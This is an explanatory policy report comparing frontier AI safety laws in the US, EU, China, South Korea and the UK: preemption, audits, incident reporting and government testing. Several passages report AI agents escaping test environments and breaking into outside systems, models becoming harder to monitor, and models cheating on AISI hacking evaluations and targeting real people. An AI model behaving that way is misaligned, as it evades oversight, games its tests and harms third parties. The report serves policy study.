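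If the federal law sets only a minimum, Illinois's audit duty should still apply to this company, since the federal bill does not require it to have an audit. The answer is less clear for a company that has spent $2 billion on AI, because both laws would require an audit. Illinois's auditors would check more, including whether the company published the required reports and avoided misleading statements. The July text of the FRONTIER Act requires the annual auditor to check only whether the company complied with its framework. But the federal penalties are much higher. The maximum federal fine for an audit that was 100 days late would be $100 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

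The answer could also depend on whether a court compares whole laws or individual duties. A court comparing whole laws might find Illinois's weaker because it defines critical safety incidents so narrowly. If the court compared each duty separately, the state's audit requirement could stand even if its incident rules were preempted. Companies subject to both audit laws could probably hire one auditor to prepare both reports, so a federal floor would not necessarily double the cost.

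Trahan has not released the full text of her rewrite, so it is unclear who would decide which law is more protective. If the bill does not assign the decision to anyone, federal and state judges will make it case by case and might disagree for years. A developer could refuse the Illinois audit, wait for the attorney general to sue, and argue that federal law had displaced the requirement.

Illinois law partly addresses overlap with federal rules. A state agency must identify any federal rules on reporting and audits that are at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and a developer can then meet its Illinois duties by following those rules. California and New York have similar provisions, but only for incident reports. The Illinois agency can decide what satisfies Illinois law, but not whether a federal statute overrides it.

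Congress could let the Commerce Department decide whether a state AI law is "more protective" than the federal one, much as the Transportation Department reviews state truck safety laws. That would produce one answer for the whole country, but the officials deciding would work for a president who has tried to stop state AI laws. It would be better to define "more protective" in the bill. Federal health privacy rules already do this for state privacy laws, and one of their tests is whether a state law gives patients greater access to their own records. A federal AI law could count a shorter reporting deadline, coverage of more developers or a more thorough audit as more protective, and require courts to compare each duty separately.

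### Industry's case for one rulebook

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argues that companies operating nationwide need one standard. Its president, Matt Schruers, says that inconsistent definitions create uncertainty and that small businesses may leave states where compliance is too hard. He cites state laws that require companies to verify users' ages but limit the personal information they can collect to do it.

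These problems are real, but they have little to do with frontier safety laws. The three state laws put most of their duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so a small business using someone else's model has no duties under them. The FRONTIER Act would leave state laws protecting minors in place, so it would not solve the problem in Schruers's example.

In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that, or 94%, is extra tax revenue he expects if companies adopt AI faster, according to Broadband Breakfast. The estimate relies on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much AI raises productivity. If faster adoption produced only half the extra revenue, the total would fall to about $320 billion.

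The estimate concerns state AI laws in general. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, so three laws on the safety practices of a few very large developers would account for only part of any effect. A law that slowed adoption slightly could still be worthwhile if it helped prevent a catastrophe.

Law firms disagree about how much of a patchwork state laws already form. Levi and colleagues describe Illinois's law as adding to the patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws substantially harmonized and a de facto national standard. The second description is more accurate for frontier safety, because the laws use the same thresholds and nearly identical definitions, and a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will meet all three normal deadlines. Industry has a stronger argument about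 the future, because New York can add reporting rules and dozens of other states could pass laws that differ more.

### The states' case against preemption

State lawmakers argue that they acted because Congress did not. Fiefia was one of 203 legislators from 42 states who signed a letter on 16 June opposing the draft's three-year freeze. They warned that companies would use the freeze in court against state measures it was not meant to block. Their fear is reasonable because companies such as OpenAI both develop models and run the products built on them. If a state regulated one of those products, OpenAI could argue that the state was really regulating the model's development. Section 9(b) reduces this risk by listing three areas instead of covering development as a whole.

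Another objection is the length of a freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said at a panel on 1 December. A state that noticed a new danger in the first month might have to wait almost three years to address it, unless Congress acted first. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn existing state protections into a federal ceiling.

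But Fiefia also said the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. The disagreement over frontier models is therefore narrower than the general argument about preemption. Many of the draft's critics could accept strong federal rules on these models if states did not have to give up their own powers first.

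Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, suggested at the same panel that Congress identify the strongest state protections and match them. Courts could then settle direct conflicts under ordinary rules, without a broad preemption clause. For frontier models, Congress would need to include Illinois's annual audits, with coverage at least as wide, and California's whistleblower protections. Companies would have fewer reasons to complain about differences between states, but states could still add new duties later. Schruers would probably want some protection against that. He said preemption "for its own sake" was not the objective, which suggests CCIA might accept less than a complete ban on state laws.

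Of the three panelists, Butler did not expect a comprehensive federal law within a year, Fiefia was not confident of one, and Schruers expected some movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be. If their doubts are right, Illinois's first audits could begin in January 2028, before Congress has decided whether to allow them.

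## The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union already has a law of the kind Congress is debating. Since 2 August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. A year later, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce those duties through its AI Office. By 4 December 2026 it had sent questions to more than 30 companies but had not fined any of them under these rules.

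### Which models the duties cover

The strictest duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in most American bills. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, as Steptoe explains. The Commission can raise or lower the compute threshold without a new law, whereas the FRONTIER Act would only let officials raise theirs.

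Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission's guidelines expect developers to estimate compute before the main training run begins. A company that decided on 1 March to train a model using 3 × 10^25 operations would therefore have to notify the Commission by 15 March, perhaps months before release. It could argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but the duties apply unless the Commission agrees.

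Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A startup that spends $500 fine-tuning a large model would therefore not normally take on those duties.

All developers of general-purpose models must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Open-source developers can be exempt from some of these requirements unless their model poses systemic risk. Developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

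Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming)
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use
- keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay"
- protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack

The risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Act sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage, so developers are less certain about what they must look for.

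### Release without official approval

A developer that has evaluated its model and dealt with the risks can release it without the AI Office's approval. China, by contrast, requires some public AI services to pass a government review first. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The company makes that decision unless the Commission uses its enforcement powers.

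Unlike the rules for general-purpose models, the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems require a check before sale. A high-risk system is a product used for something sensitive, such as hiring, credit scoring or medical care. Its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which establishes that the product meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight. Many providers can do this themselves. An outside body is involved mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices.

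In 2026 the EU postponed the main duties for sensitive uses of AI to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. The delay did not affect Article 55. If an employer's hiring software runs on a frontier model, the model's developer already has testing duties, but most of the software company's duties don't begin until December 2027.

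### What the Code of Practice asks developers to do

Article 55 is short and leaves room for doubt about how much testing is enough. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, independent experts appointed by the Commission, give the most detailed answer in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing the Code is voluntary. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

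A developer that signs the Code starts by writing a safety framework, which sets out when it will evaluate a model, which levels of risk it considers acceptable, and what it will do as a model approaches an unacceptable level. The framework is due within four weeks of the developer notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) combines the Code's requirements with those of California's SB 53, which suggests that a company can largely satisfy both with one document.

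The developer then applies the framework to each model. It identifies the risks, always including four the Code specifies: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It tests the model for each risk and estimates how likely and how severe the harm could be. If the risk is unacceptable even with safeguards, the developer has to hold the model back or restrict it. The developer sets its own limits, so a lenient framework could still permit a dangerous release, as it could under the FRONTIER Act's annual audit. But the AI Office can read the framework and challenge it.

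The developer puts the results in a model report, which the AI Office must receive by the time the model reaches the market. In the report, the developer explains why it considers the risks acceptable and describes the evaluations in enough detail for officials to judge them. A developer acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim one, so officials might not get the complete evidence until three weeks after the model's release.

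Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model unless it is as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the developer searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. The second exception could matter a great deal because few organizations can do this work. The developer also picks the evaluator, a weakness the Code shares with American proposals for audits that developers arrange themselves.

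The Code replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines for reporting incidents. The deadlines run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved.

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
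| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights protections | 15 days |

The developer must update its report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. If the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal had hit a European agency and counted as serious, OpenAI's first report would have been due on 17 August, two days after the FRONTIER Act's deadline and two days before H.R. 9477's.

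### Signatories and non-signatories

The Commission's list of signatories to the Code includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). When the Code opened for signature in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act.

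A company that refuses to sign the Code must still follow the law. Under Article 55, it must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The guidelines suggest that it compare its measures with the Code's and explain any gaps. They also warn that it may receive more requests for information. Meta, for instance, could use a different incident process, but would have to persuade officials that it worked as well as the Code's. Signing makes a company's dealings with the regulator more predictable, but does not protect it if it breaks the Act.

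For models already on the market when the duties began, the rules become enforceable only in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Most leading models are newer than that, so the extension now matters little at the frontier.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a developer to reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The maximum fine for a developer of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could therefore owe up to €600 million, and one with €100 million could owe up to €15 million. The Act's better-known fines of up to 7% are for banned practices, such as social scoring.

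A regulation that took effect on 10 August sets out how the Commission evaluates a model. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission can demand access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, including everything the developer's own employees can see. It can also require the developer to turn off logging of the tests. Otherwise, the developer could learn the questions from the logs and train its next model to answer them well.

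The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation, and it must consider whether they have had a contract with any AI developer in the previous 12 months. A strict approach to past ties would exclude many of the organizations that know frontier models best.

Before fining a company, the Commission must give it at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, but it must first make a preliminary finding that the developer broke the Act. The commerce secretary's emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act would require an imminent catastrophic risk but no violation, so they could stop a developer that had followed every rule.

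The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent a separate set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Some press accounts treat all 30 as safety inquiries, which overstates the size of the safety effort.

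OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their agents' break-ins before announcing them in July, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report described by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November the office asked how many incidents there had been, which ones affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

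The Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December but may wait until January. The Commission's official position is only that it is assessing the replies.

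### How general-purpose models got into the Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Its draft regulated particular uses of AI and had no rules for general-purpose models. To become law, the Act needed the agreement of both the elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the 27 national governments. The Council began adding provisions on general-purpose AI late in 2021 and adopted its position on 6 December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Parliament then wrote a separate set of duties for "foundation models" and approved its version in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

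Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission spent the next six months combining the texts in closed meetings called trilogues. In November, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules on foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The three countries had enough population between them to block the law in the Council, but blocking it also required a fourth country. After three days of talks, the negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. They kept binding duties but reserved the heaviest for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and left much of the detail to a code of practice. Parliament approved the result in March 2024 and the Council in May.

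This route let the negotiators add a chapter to a bill that was already two years old. In the House of Representatives, a sponsor who tried this could face an objection that the amendment was not germane, or lose months while another committee reviewed it. The European negotiators worked on one text with authority from each institution, and no president could veto the outcome. They could also leave technical questions to the Commission and to experts, who wrote the Code in about nine months.

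Parliament also had some committee disputes, and took until December 2021 to settle on two committees to lead jointly. More than five years passed between the proposal and the first enforcement powers over general-purpose models. The public could not watch the bargaining that produced the rules for these models. Congress comes closest to this method when its leaders negotiate a single package and ask both chambers to accept it, as they did with permitting in 2026.

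### The dispute over testing

The late addition of models probably explains part of the Act's most serious ambiguity. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but Article 55 requires developers to address risks that arise from a model's development. This leaves it unclear how the Act applies to tests, which is when all of the summer's break-ins happened.

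Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, say the current rules do not cover the testing phase. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* that the law applies from the testing phase onward if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Article 2 contains no such condition. Its exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not fit an agent escaping from a simulation well.

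The Commission has a better argument when a developer runs a dangerous experiment with a model already on sale, because the exemption covers only testing before release. For unreleased models, the Commission could argue that a break-in shows the developer failed to assess risks during internal research, which Bloomberg's sources considered possible. Andrš (2026) also argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that a model may fall under the Act even if it is never released to the public. A court may eventually have to decide. Congress could avoid the problem by stating that developers' duties begin with training.

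### Staff, access and political will

Benifei also says the AI Office has far too few people. It employs around 125, according to The New Indian Express. Agence Europe reported an earlier count of 140, including 40 who worked on AI safety. The Commission has tried to make up for this with a panel of 60 scientific experts and a lead scientific adviser, and it is still building its own secure test environments. These should help, but part-time advisers cannot replace staff who know a company's models well enough to notice when a report leaves something out.

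In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarizes, the signatories complain that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to verify claims about training compute and test results. The Commission already has the legal power to do this, so the complaint is mainly about capacity and willingness.

Access is harder for the EU to control. It took the EU months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the US export restrictions, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. Since August the Commission has been able to order a developer to provide access, but the US government could forbid it, and an American developer would almost certainly obey the US government.

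The EU also abandoned a planned law on AI liability, so people harmed by a model must rely on other rules, such as national law. Benifei and his colleagues consider this a gap. The Commission points to the Act's duties to prevent harm, which do not compensate victims.

In July 2025, more than 40 European firms asked for a two-year pause in the Act, saying that unclear and overlapping rules would hurt their competitiveness. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier refused. The Commission kept to the dates for general-purpose models, but the firms later got much of the delay they wanted for high-risk systems.

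President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and the EU official conceded that Europe's dependence on American technology might make it hesitate to use its full powers. The Commission was willing to fine Google €890 million in July 2026 under a different law, on digital markets. But banning a leading AI model, unlike a fine, would hurt European businesses that rely on it. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen also wants international rules, and said after the midterms that working with Congress offered a chance to discuss them.

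## Testing rules in China, South Korea and the United Kingdom

China comes closest to requiring government approval before release. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. Under Article 17, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of shaping public opinion or mobilizing people must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. Regulators read this broadly enough to cover most general-purpose chatbots.

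### China's filing system

In practice, filing works much like applying for a license. The company sends its own assessment to the provincial office of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its user agreement. Officials can question the model themselves before the national office makes a final decision. A company that builds an app on someone else's approved model goes through a simpler registration.

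China's national regulator had completed 346 filings by the end of March 2025. It reviews hundreds of services, many of them far less capable than a frontier model, while most American bills would cover only a handful of developers.

A technical document from early 2024 first set out what the Article 17 assessment should contain, according to SESEC, a European standards project in China. Out-Law's *China issues guidance for generative AI service providers* explains that companies used it to assess themselves and officials used it to check them. Since 1 November 2025 there has also been a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It is formally a recommended standard, but its introduction ties it to filing, so a company that ignored it would have to satisfy the regulator in some other way.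 DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei's cloud business helped draft the standard, and although they know the technology well, they also had an interest in a test they could pass.

### How the Chinese test works

The standard's reference method uses three sets of questions, which the company must update at least once a month.

| What the test measures | Minimum questions in the set | Minimum sample | Result needed |
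|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers contain prohibited or harmful content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Whether the model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Whether the model answers questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

For the content test, people check the answers to one sample of 1,000 questions, and software checks the answers to another. The model passes if at least 90% of the answers in each sample have no problems.

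The third set of questions stops a company from passing by making its model refuse everything. The questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, as well as gender, age and health. The model can refuse at most 15 questions in a sample of 300.

Under the standard, a company also must not use a source of training data if more than 5% of the content in a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". The company must assess the model again after important updates.

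The content test covers 31 types of risk. The first eight include inciting subversion, undermining national unity, promoting terrorism and spreading harmful falsehoods. Nine concern discrimination, and the others include copyright infringement, invasion of privacy and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The test set needs at least 50 questions on each of the first 17 types and 20 on each of the other 14, for a total of 1,130. The company can choose the subjects of the other 870 questions in the 2,000-question set.

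None of the 31 types covers what a model can do. Instructions for making a pathogen might count as illegal content, but the test does not measure how much a model could help someone make one. A 90% pass mark is also far too low for that kind of danger, because a model that gave usable weapons instructions in one answer out of 100 could easily pass.

The company also writes the test questions. The standard suggests using a set of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. If the same questions appear in the final assessment, the model may score well only because it has learned the answers. Officials can reduce this problem by asking their own questions. CSET, which translated the standard, doubts that China can enforce the standard's stricter parts while companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

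### Frontier risks in Chinese policy

Other Chinese documents deal with frontier risks more directly. The voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, discusses loss of control and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 commits the state to stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks, but does not require any particular test.

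The filing rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A developer that only uses a model internally, or offers it only abroad, does not have to file. The rules therefore would not have covered an internal evaluation like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach. Once a service is public, regulators can issue warnings, order changes or suspend it.

### South Korea's safety duties

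South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It has separate rules for transparency, for frontier models and for "high-impact" AI in sensitive fields, according to IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that a model can fall under more than one set of rules. For example, a hospital might use a frontier model to help diagnose patients.

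South Korea's rules for frontier models are in Article 32. A draft notice from the Ministry of Science and ICT generally set the threshold at 10^26 operations, the figure most American bills use, and added risk criteria, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. A model could therefore cross the compute threshold and still fall outside the rules. The developer of a covered model must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, manage safety incidents, and send the results to the ministry.

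The developer does most of the checking. The ministry can investigate, and the act creates an AI Safety Research Institute whose work includes evaluation, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). But the developer does not need approval from either to release a model.

The maximum fine under South Korea's AI law is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, according to IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*. The fines apply to companies that fail to tell users about certain AI services, fail to appoint a required representative in South Korea, or disobey an order to stop or correct a violation. If a developer skipped its risk assessment, the ministry would first have to order it to do one, and could fine it only if it refused. The FRONTIER Act's maximum fine for violating a safety framework is $1 million a day, so one day's fine could be about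 50 times South Korea's maximum.

These fines are mostly on hold because the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year when it published its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* in November 2025. The US government's International Trade Administration says the ministry will generally defer investigations during this time too, except after serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations. Fines could therefore begin on 22 January 2027, unless the ministry extends the grace period.

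*South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the ministry rejected companies' calls to suspend the duties themselves. A developer that ignores Article 32 this year is still breaking the law, although it probably won't face any consequences. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the government has deliberately weakened the law by delaying penalties and narrowing its reach, and quotes official documents that compare the effect to a "regulatory moratorium". This criticism is fair for 2026, but the ministry's first response to a developer that refuses to cooperate after the grace period will be better evidence of how seriously it takes the law.

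### Access to models in Britain

The United Kingdom has no law requiring developers to have their models tested, but the government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. By February 2024, AISI was testing models before their release. Its budget is much larger than CAISI's.

AISI tests models before and after release, by agreement with their developers. It looks for dangerous abilities, tries to get past safeguards, and suggests improvements. The developer decides whether to act on the results. AI minister Kanishka Narayan said in a written answer to Parliament that AISI had tested more than 30 models (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

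On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time Anthropic had excluded AISI from pre-release testing. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that no organization outside the United States had received the model.

On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior US official defended the request by saying "they're American companies". But AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release earlier that month, so the White House did not block its access completely. By 12 October, Narayan had announced that AISI was testing frontier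 models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that an institute relying on companies to volunteer "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. A British law would help if a company preferred not to cooperate, but it would have the same weakness as the EU's access powers if Washington told the company not to.

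Open-weight models, which anyone can download, do not present this problem. In July, AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the hacking ability of one of them, China's Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models.

### AISI's test of GPT-5.5

In spring 2026, AISI tested how well OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could hack. It gave the model 95 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software and breaking into websites, at four levels of difficulty. On the hardest tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time on average, compared with 68.6% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 52.4% for the earlier GPT-5.4, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

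AISI also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and was only the second model to do so. This shows that the model can carry out a long attack in a simulation, but with only ten attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. GPT-5.5's small lead over Mythos Preview on the short tasks could also be due to chance.

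The evaluation had no pass mark. If GPT-5.5 had succeeded in all ten attempts, AISI could have told OpenAI and the British government, but no British law gave anyone a specific power to stop the release.

Newer models have made these tests harder to run. In July, AISI reported that models had cheated in all its evaluations of hacking ability. In 10 of the 122 runs of one challenge, agents attacked or otherwise targeted real people and organizations. A law that gave the US Energy Department or CAISI dangerous models to test would therefore need rules to contain the government's own tests.

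### Calls for a British bill

The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but its government has not introduced a bill. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer from April 2026, Narayan (2026) argued that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use. This position allows for special rules on frontier models but does not promise them.

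The break-ins by AI agents increased the pressure to legislate. "We will legislate wherever necessary," Narayan said in October, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The government is considering changes to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now in the House of Lords, to improve the reporting of serious AI incidents and near-misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, pointed out that the announcement set no timetable and placed no duties on developers. She warned that the reporting duty might fall only on the victims, such as a hospital or power company. Victims cannot report what the developer knew before the break-in.

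On 18 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has members from three parties, called for much more. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), identifies ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any legal power to get access to models. It also notes that companies have no obligation to act when AISI's assessment of a model differs from their own.

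The House of Commons select committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* describes a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent checks of safety claims, pause dangerous training or testing, and delay or ban a release. Keeping the two bodies separate makes sense because developers may be more open with AISI if it cannot fine them. But the regulator would still need AISI's results to decide whether to stop a model, so developers might become more guarded with AISI.

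The committee cannot force the government to accept any of this. By convention the government replies within two months, so its answer should come around mid-January 2027, soon after the new Congress begins.

### Comparison with the EU and the US bills

Japan's 2025 AI law relies on cooperation and government guidance and sets no fines. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have regulated high-impact systems, lapsed in January 2025 when the government ended the parliamentary session.

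The American arrangements are less voluntary in practice than on paper. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported that in June, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers.

The table describes the July text of the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act discussion draft of 2 December.

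| | Who tests | Before what event | Main risks | Can the government stop a release? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | The company, with government review | Launch of a public service | Prohibited and harmful content | Yes | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |
| South Korea | The developer | None specified; duties apply throughout the model's life | Safety risks of frontier models | It can order a company to stop a violation | 30 million won, mostly on hold |
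| United Kingdom | AISI, by agreement | Often release | Mainly national security risks and loss of control | No specific power | None |
| European Union | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | Release | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Yes | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| United States today | CAISI and other agencies, by agreement | Often release | National security risks | No specific power, though officials have used export controls | None for refusing a test |
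| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Deployment outside the company | Broad, including threats to infrastructure and civil liberties | Only if the developer does not take part | No maximum; at least $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, with auditors and verifiers for larger companies | No outside test required before each release | Catastrophic risk | Yes, if the risk is imminent | $1 million a day for most violations; $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |
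| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators | Internal use or release | Set by federal safety standards | Yes | Civil penalties |

### Lessons for Congress

Congress could copy China's practice of publishing the sample size and the pass mark in advance. Congress would need much stricter limits for help with weapons, and an outside body should write the questions and keep them secret. The Chinese check on unnecessary refusals is also worth copying, because a model that refused every question about viruses would look safe but be useless to a vaccine researcher.

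China's power to withhold approval would be harder for the United States to copy. An American developer that was denied approval would sue, and the agency would have to defend its evidence and its reading of the statute, whereas a Chinese company has little chance of overturning the internet regulator's decision in court. Most of the Chinese test would also be unconstitutional in the United States, because the First Amendment does not let the government keep a chatbot off the market for criticizing the political system. A test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon would be much easier to defend.

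South Korea's experience suggests that Congress should decide on penalties and start dates together with the duties. A grace period gives companies time to prepare, and the exception for serious harm is sensible. But a $20,000 fine can work only if companies have other reasons to stay on good terms with the ministry. Korean companies that want government support may have such reasons, but the largest American developers could treat the fine as a trivial expense.

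Britain shows that a government can build a capable testing body within months and without a new law, if it pays for one. CAISI is legally free to do similar work now but lacks the money. Most of the leading developers are American companies, so Congress, unlike Parliament, can order them to hand over a model without worrying that another government will forbid it.

The law would be easier to pass in the United Kingdom than in the United States. The British government has a large majority in the House of Commons, and the House of Lords can usually only delay a bill. If ministers accepted the committee's proposals, they could probably have a law within a year or so. In Congress, a similar bill would need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who opposes regulation.
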